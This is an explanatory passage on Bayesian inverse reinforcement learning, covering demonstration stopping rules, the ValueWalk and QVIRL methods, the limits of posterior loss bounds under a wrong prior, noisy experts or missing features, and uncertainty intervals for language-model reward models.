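A successor, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), adjusts the policy gradually instead of solving a linear program. It infers the posterior from preferences between demonstrated trajectories. It reports significant improvements over other imitation methods when limited demonstrations leave the reward very ambiguous.

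### Knowing when to stop

The hospital robot was supposed to keep requesting demonstrations until its bound was low enough. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a stopping rule. They first give the loss a natural unit by dividing it by the gap between the best policy and a random one:

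normalised loss = (V* − V(π)) / (V* − V(π_random))

Normalised loss is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for a random one. After each demonstration, the robot updates the posterior and computes the 95% Value at Risk of its normalised loss, with the same kind of allowance for sampling error as Brown and Niekum use. It stops when the result is at or below a threshold the user chose, such as 0.3.

Trinh and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones. The first stops when the learned policy has stayed the same for several demonstrations in a row. The second sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the learned policy agrees with all of them. The tests covered two tasks with discrete states, a grid world and driving, and two with continuous states, landing a spacecraft and steering around a pit of lava. Each demonstration was a single optimal action in a randomly chosen state for the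 discrete tasks and a whole trajectory for the continuous ones.

The rules were compared by F1 score, which is 1 if the robot always stops when its true loss is below the threshold and never stops otherwise. In the grid and driving tasks, the Bayesian rule scored close to 1 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. It needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the rule that sets some demonstrations aside, although the difference in F1 was not statistically significant. The rule that waits for an unchanged policy needed slightly fewer demonstrations in these tasks but was much less accurate. A policy can stay the same because several demonstrations in a row repeat the same information.

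These savings are limited. In a related test, where the robot stopped once it was confident of beating an existing policy by a set percentage, it needed an action from about 67% of all states in the grid and driving tasks. Trinh and colleagues report similar figures for the main rule. By comparison, they calculate that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee would require 64,963 trajectories even for a threshold of 0.5. The share of states needed fell by about 13% when the robot chose where to ask for help, each time requesting an action in the state where its Value at Risk was highest.

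People were better teachers than random selection. In a study with 11 participants and a threshold of 0.3, the Bayesian rule stopped after much less teaching than the other two rules.

| Stopping rule | Grid: share of states shown | Grid: user rating out of 5 | Driving: share of states shown | Driving: user rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian bound | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Unchanged policy | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
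| Demonstrations set aside | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The differences in the share of states were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. Of the participants' actions, 14% were suboptimal in the grid and 8% in driving. Trinh and colleagues think the rule needed less data than in simulation because people chose informative states to demonstrate.

### Computing costs and larger tasks

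Sampling takes a lot of computation because the program has to solve a complete planning problem at every step. Each posterior in Brown and Niekum's experiments required 10,000 solutions, so 200 grid worlds required 2 million for every number of demonstrations they tested. This is manageable with 81 cells, especially since each solution can start from the previous one. Brown and Niekum call the repeated planning one of the main drawbacks of their approach, and Trinh and colleagues also list it as a limitation. Choosing a policy afterwards takes little computation by comparison. BROIL took an average of 119 seconds on a laptop for a grid of 3,600 cells, with the sampled rewards already supplied.

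*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids the repeated planning by sampling Q-values and working out the reward from them. Finding Q-values from a reward means planning a long way ahead, but the reverse takes one step:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × (average over next states s′ of the highest Q*(s′, a′))

ValueWalk calculates rewards from values. For example, if the rest of a trip is worth −1.0 from one road cell and −0.8 from the next, then without discounting, the first cell must have a reward of −0.2. ValueWalk scales better than Ramachandran and Amir's sampler on tasks with discrete states, and it also works with continuous states.

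Bajgar and colleagues also start from Q-values but replace sampling with variational inference, which gradually adjusts a simple distribution to fit the posterior. A neural network takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the Q-value, and a list of numbers that determines how strongly that Q-value is correlated with others. The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the expert's choices unchanged. Training adjusts the network to make the expert's actions probable while keeping the implied rewards close to the prior.

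The method, QVIRL, was tested on 100 random 8×8 grids with five short demonstrations each, using 5,000 samples from ValueWalk as the reference. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward of a state 90.1% of the time, compared with 88.8% for ValueWalk and 52.1% for AVRIL, an earlier variational method.

A loss bound depends on the extremes of the posterior, and QVIRL was less accurate there. Bajgar and colleagues used each method's posterior to find one policy with the best average performance and another with the best average over the worst 10% of rewards. They then scored the policies on the reference posterior, using a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the optimal policy for the true reward gets 100.

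| Posterior used | Policy optimized for | Average score | Average score in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | Average | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | Worst 10% | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Average | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | Worst 10% | 89.6 | 49.7 |

With QVIRL, the cautious policy scored 17 points lower on average and 0.7 points higher in the worst cases, and the gain is well within the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues attribute QVIRL's lower worst-case scores to a less accurate approximation of the posterior's tail.

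QVIRL is the first Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning method to learn directly from screen pixels. With 20 expert trajectories per game, it scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong method that gives only a point estimate, scored 20.0 and 740. Training QVIRL took about 90 minutes for Pong and 7 hours for Space Invaders on one GPU, while each run on the smaller tasks took 2 to 15 minutes on one CPU core. For the two games, Bajgar and colleagues report scores and how well the method predicts the expert's actions, but no bounds on policy loss. They also had no reference posterior for these games, so the calibration they found on the small grids remains untested at this scale.

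## How far can the posterior bound be trusted?

A 95% bound computed from a posterior holds in at least 95% of cases if the prior matches how often different rewards occur and the model of the expert matches how experts choose. A simulation can show why. Suppose a simulator draws a reward from the prior, has an expert with that reward produce demonstrations, and repeats this millions of times. Among runs with the same demonstrations, the rewards follow the posterior, so the 95% point of the posterior loss is at or above the true loss in at least 95% of those runs.

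Brown and Niekum tested their bound under almost exactly these conditions. They drew the true weights in each grid world uniformly from all weight vectors whose absolute values sum to 1, and they used the same distribution as the prior. Their bound at α = 0.95 is the 478th smallest of 495 sampled losses. If the samples are independent draws from the right posterior, the true loss is like one more draw, equally likely to take any of the 496 places in the ranking. The bound should then hold in at least 478/496 = 96.4% of worlds. They report 98%, and with 200 worlds the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. At α = 0.99, the expected number of failures in 200 worlds is less than one by the same argument, and they report none.

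The test confirms that the sampling program works. It also suggests that some simplifications do little harm, such as modelling an optimal expert with a rationality parameter of 100. But the high accuracy is close to what Bayes' theorem predicts, so it is weak evidence about tasks whose rewards do not come from the prior.

### Rewards that the prior makes unlikely

Even a uniform prior over eight weights makes some rewards very rare. The largest weight averages 0.34, and the chance that any weight exceeds 0.9 is 8 × 0.1⁷, less than one in a million. The 200 test worlds almost certainly included no such reward. A hospital's reward could easily have a weight that large, because dropping a patient may matter more than nine times as much as everything else combined.

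The percentage is an average over the prior, so a 95% bound can fail every time for particular rewards. Suppose the delivery expert is optimal and always takes the detour, and the prior gives equal weight to every gravel cost g from 0 to 1, with a road cost of 1 − g. The posterior over g is uniform between 0.75 and 1. The short route's loss, 4g − 3, is therefore uniform between 0 and 1, and the 95% bound is 0.95. This bound fails every time if g is above 0.9875. More trips from the same start won't help, because they fit every cost in the range equally well. If a company's customers all had fragile cargo, and so a gravel cost near 1, its 95% bounds would never hold.

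The guarantee also requires that the evaluation policy contain no information about the true reward beyond what the demonstrations give. Brown and Niekum broke this condition in the test where they added wrong actions to the optimal policy, because they needed the true reward to identify wrong actions. With one demonstration, every posterior bound except the one at α = 0.99 lost accuracy as the number of wrong actions grew. A hospital would face the same problem if someone who knew what the nurses wanted had sabotaged the robot's policy.

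### An expert who makes random mistakes

Brown and Niekum also tested what happens when the expert does not fit the model. At each step, their expert took an optimal action with 80% probability and a random one otherwise. They computed the 0.95 bound in 200 grid worlds with several values of the rationality parameter c. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave highly accurate bounds that were tighter than the worst-case feature-count bound. With c = 50, the bound was often below the true loss, and 50 is within the range of 25 to 500 that earlier papers had used for expert demonstrations.

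The delivery example shows how a high c produces a bound that is too low. Suppose there are only two routes and the true gravel cost is 0.8, so the short route has a loss of 0.2. The expert usually takes the detour but once takes the short route by mistake. Brown and Niekum's program removes duplicate choices, so it would keep one choice of each route. The reward that best explains this record makes the two routes equally good, and a higher c concentrates the posterior more tightly around that reward.

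| Rationality parameter c | 95% bound on the short route's loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

With c = 50, the model assumes that the expert would almost never choose a route worse by 0.2, so it treats the mistake as evidence that the short route is nearly as good. Keeping the duplicates does not solve the problem. If 10 trips in 100 are mistakes, setting c = 50 makes the most likely gap between the routes only 0.04.

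No single value of c describes this noisy expert correctly. In the grid, a random choice among four actions makes the best action 17 times as likely as any particular wrong one, however bad the wrong one is. In the softmax model, the ratio is exp(c × gap), where the gap is the difference in value between the two actions. The two ratios match when the gap is about 2.8 for c = 1, 0.28 for c = 10, and 0.06 for c = 50. The model with c = 50 therefore underestimates the probability of any mistake with a gap much larger than 0.06.

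A low c isn't always the cautious choice. With c = 0, the posterior equals the prior, because the model assumes that the expert acts at random. For the short route, the uniform prior on g gives a 95% bound of 0.8. If g is 0.97, the loss is 0.88, so this bound fails. The posterior for an optimal expert who always takes the detour gives a bound of 0.95, which holds. Ignoring the demonstrations lowers the bound here because the prior favours the short route.

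Bajgar and colleagues studied the same parameter, which they call β, with their variational method QVIRL. They generated demonstrations from four kinds of expert, ranging from random to optimal, and ran the method on each set with all four values of β. They compared how much probability the expert and the learner gave to the best action. With little data, the method did best when β was set for a less reliable expert than the real one. They conclude that it appears better to underestimate the expert's rationality slightly than to overestimate it. This conclusion agrees with the noisy-expert test, but their comparison measures how well the method predicts actions, not how often a bound on policy loss holds.

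Ideally, a program would learn the parameter from the demonstrations. Brown and Niekum mention a method that does this from many demonstrations of differing quality, and leave open whether it can work with a few demonstrations of similar quality. Bajgar and colleagues also leave inferring β and the reward together to future work.

### What the confidence level covers

The confidence level in Brown and Niekum's bound, the second 95%, accounts only for sampling error, not for a wrong prior or a wrong model of the expert.

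Suppose the true gravel cost is again 0.8, but the expert has misjudged the gravel and always takes the short route. With c = 10 and a uniform prior on g, the probability that the cost is 0.8 or more is only 0.4% after one trip. The 95% bound on the short route's loss is 0, while the true loss is 0.2. If the program counts ten trips as independent evidence, the probability falls to about one in 400 billion. Running the sampler for much longer would make the estimate of this posterior's quantile almost exact, but the bound would still be 0.

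Even the sampling error can be larger than the formula allows. The formula assumes independent samples, but neighbouring samples may still be similar when the program keeps only every 20th one. If Brown and Niekum's 495 samples held only as much information as 100 independent ones, the bound would have to move from about the 97th percentile of the sampled losses to the 99th. The error is worse if the chain never reaches some region of plausible rewards, because choosing a higher percentile cannot account for losses the chain has not sampled.

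The confidence level also holds only for a single policy chosen without looking at the samples. Brown and Niekum's search for a less risky policy compares many policies on the same samples. Some policies will have a low risk estimate only because of the rewards the chain happened to sample, and the search tends to select them. An engineer can correct for this by drawing a fresh set of samples and recomputing the bound for the final policy.

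### A missing feature

Both the feature-count bound and the posterior bound can miss a loss that depends on something not in the feature list. Suppose the delivery map has a second detour, also five road cells long, that passes a school. The expert always takes the quiet detour, and the robot takes the one past the school. If the only features are road and gravel, the two routes have identical counts and the feature-count bound is 0. Every reward in the posterior gives the two routes the same value, so the posterior bound is also close to 0. The true loss is how much worse it is to drive past the school, and more demonstrations will not reveal it.

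Syed and Schapire's sample-size formula includes a term for the part of the reward that the features cannot express, although the designer has to supply its size. Brown and Niekum's bound has no such term. If the missing part is at most ε_R at every step, the policy loss can differ by up to 2ε_R/(1 − γ) from the loss computed with the listed features. With γ = 0.9 and ε_R = 0.05, the difference can be as large as 1, which is more than the 0.94 bound that Brown and Niekum report after one demonstration.

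Adding this amount corrects the feature-count bound if the expert is optimal and the counts are exact. It does not fully correct the posterior bound, because a missing feature also distorts the posterior. If the school is on the short route, an expert who avoids the school appears to be avoiding gravel. The posterior will then assign too much probability to large gravel penalties, and the bound will be too high for a robot that crosses harmless gravel elsewhere.

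This kind of error could occur in the driving test. The simulator tracks 12 features of the car's situation, but the reward uses only six. Tailgating is not one of the six, so if a demonstrator changed lanes to keep a safe distance, the model could attribute the choice only to lanes and collisions.

Comparing the expert's choices with the model's predictions can sometimes reveal the problem. In the example with two detours, the model predicts that the expert will pick each one equally often. If the expert picks the quiet one in all ten trials, that result had a 1 in 1,024 chance under every reward in the model. The posterior doesn't change, because the same factor multiplies the probability of every reward, but an engineer who checks the fit will see that the model is missing something.

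### Agreement with the posterior and with the truth

A calibration test can compare a method's output with the exact posterior or with the true reward. Bajgar and colleagues do both for QVIRL and AVRIL on their 100 random grids, using ValueWalk samples in place of the exact posterior.

| Measure | Compared with | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward of a state inside the 90% interval | Truth | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
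| Expert's action probability inside the 90% interval | Truth | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Distance between reward distributions | ValueWalk | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Distance between predicted policies | ValueWalk | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |

By the first two measures, QVIRL is well calibrated and AVRIL is badly overconfident. But on the last measure, QVIRL is not much better than AVRIL. Its distance of 0.207 means that its predictions of the expert's behaviour differ from ValueWalk's on about a fifth of the probability. A method can therefore have accurate intervals on average without reproducing the posterior closely.

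The comparison with the truth has the same limitation as Brown and Niekum's test. Bajgar and colleagues drew the true rewards from the same normal distribution they used as the prior, and gave the methods the β used to generate the demonstrations. Even a method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would then have 90% intervals that contain the true reward 90% of the time. The five demonstrations cover at most 25 of the 64 states, so the posterior may be close to the prior in many states. The test can still reveal overconfidence, as it did with AVRIL.

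AVRIL's failure shows that an approximation can ruin calibration even when the prior and the expert model are right. On a separate 3×3 grid, its standard deviation for the reward fell below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where the correct standard deviations were between 40 and 64. The result depends heavily on a setting that controls how closely the rewards must agree with the Q-values. Raising this setting from 0.2 to 0.5 reduced the standard deviation to almost zero in eight states, and lowering it to 0.1 essentially returned the prior.

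The intervals in the table are for single rewards and action probabilities. A bound on policy loss depends on sums of rewards over many states, so the correlations between rewards must also be right. On the same grids, the policy with the best average performance under ValueWalk's posterior scored 112.1 under that posterior and 75.4 under the true reward, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the optimal one 100. With a correct model and unscaled rewards, the two averages should agree apart from chance. The gap is a reason for caution, but it does not prove that the posterior is too optimistic, because rescaling each grid by its own true reward can create a gap by itself.

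### Confidence sets without a prior

An alternative is to drop the prior and look for a set of rewards that contains the true reward with high probability, whatever that reward is. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a set for a learner that can choose the environment in which the expert demonstrates. For example, a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or friction, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

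The set is an ellipsoid around the estimated weights θ_k after k rounds, each with m demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights θ satisfy

(θ_k − θ)ᵀ H_k (θ_k − θ) ≤ 16d / ((1 − 1/e)² m) × ln(3ηdkm/δ)

The matrix H_k sums the sensitivity of the expert's behaviour to weight changes in each direction, over all the environments used so far. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that strongly affect behaviour and wide in the others. The effective dimension d is larger when outcomes are random, and η describes how consistently the expert picks better actions.

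The probability comes from the randomness in the demonstrations, so the guarantee applies to each reward separately. It is as strong for an unusual reward, such as one that puts nearly all its weight on dropping the patient, as for a typical one. The inequality also holds for all rounds at once after an initial warm-up, so a robot could check it after each round and stop when the set is small enough, without weakening the guarantee.

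Dropping the prior leaves the other assumptions in place. The reward must be linear in known features, with a known limit on the size of the weights, and the expert must be optimal for an objective that includes an entropy bonus, with a known η. The ellipsoid covers only the directions that at least one available environment can reveal. In the remaining directions, a posterior still has a distribution from the prior, while the confidence set gives no information. Villin and colleagues show that the reward can then cause a loss in a new environment, and that more demonstrations in the old ones cannot reduce this loss.

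The guarantee applies only once the accumulated information passes a threshold in every identifiable direction. Suppose there are eight such directions, trips have ten steps, outcomes are deterministic and the confidence is 95%. Even if every demonstration were as informative as possible in all eight directions, the formula would require about 1.6 million demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's bound becomes informative on the eight-feature grid after 93 demonstrations.

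An engineer cannot calculate when the threshold is reached, because it depends on the true reward. Villin and colleagues give a version that does not depend on the true reward, but it contains an exponential factor. For the ten-step trips above, with η = 1 and feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, that factor is e¹¹⁰, a number with 48 digits. In their experiments, they treat the warm-up length as a setting and use a third of the 100 demonstrations for it, far fewer than the theorem requires.

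The method for choosing environments still works well in these experiments. On sets of 100 random mazes, a learner that always asked for the most informative maze did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The first learner skipped the warm-up. It often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal, because an expert who then wanders at random reveals that the reachable cells are all worth the same. These results measure the quality of the learned reward, not how often the ellipsoid contains the true one.

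Villin and colleagues also analyse an expert who does not fit the model exactly, assuming that the expert behaves optimally for slightly wrong weights and that these weights are the same in every environment. The bound on the learner's loss then grows by an amount proportional to the expert's shortfall. A wrong value of η is a special case, because it has the same effect as multiplying all the weights by a constant. In that case, their limit on the expert's shortfall is proportional to the square of the relative error in η.

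The permitted error is tiny, though. The distance between the wrong weights and the right ones can be at most 1/(ηBH(H + 1)), where H is the number of steps and B is the largest length of a feature vector. With ten steps, η = 1 and B = 1, this is 1/110. If the true weight vector has length 1 and lies in the identifiable directions, an error in η of more than 0.9% breaks the assumption. The expert who takes a random action on 20% of steps would also break it, because no single set of weights produces mistakes whose frequency doesn't depend on how much reward they lose.

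### Intervals for language-model rewards

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train a reward model, a network that scores answers to a prompt. The data are people's choices between pairs of answers, and the usual model of those choices, called Bradley–Terry, gives

P(person prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. This is the softmax formula with two options, where the scores take the place of c times the Q-values. Most reward models return a single score for each answer, without any indication of how limited the training data were.

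*RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods that add an interval to the score. One trains several small networks on top of the same language model, takes the mean of their scores, and uses the standard deviation of those scores to set the interval's width. Another puts a normal prior on some of the network's parameters and approximates the posterior near its peak. The paper's experiments suggest that the model's size and starting point matter most. They also suggest that most earlier work, which started from general-purpose language models, would have done better with models already tuned to score answers.

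The intervals for two scores give a range for the preference probability. If A scores 2 ± 0.3 and B scores 1 ± 0.3, the model predicts that people prefer A 73% of the time. The intervals allow a difference between 0.4 and 1.6, so the probability ranges from 60% to 83%.

One person's choice cannot show whether a prediction of 73% is right, so *RewardUQ* groups comparisons with similar predictions and checks how often people preferred the first answer in each group. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and observed frequencies, weighted by group size. To check the intervals, *RewardUQ* also groups comparisons with similar lower limits and counts only the amount by which the average limit exceeds the observed frequency. If the lower limits in one group average 60% and people preferred the first answer 55% of the time, the error for that group is 5 percentage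 points. Upper limits are checked the same way, but count as errors only when they fall below the observed frequency.

A range of 0% to 100% for every comparison would have no error on this second measure, just as a vacuous bound on policy loss is always accurate. *RewardUQ* therefore also counts how often the two intervals do not overlap, separately for correct and incorrect predictions. Its ranking of methods rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes.

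These tests compare the model with people's choices, because nobody knows the true reward. Adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt does not change the predicted choices, so the comparisons cannot confirm an interval for a single score. If confident writing consistently misleads the people who compare answers, a model that predicts their choices will be well calibrated and still give high scores to wrong answers. The comparisons also include only answers already collected, while reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards whatever answers score highest, which may be unlike any of them.
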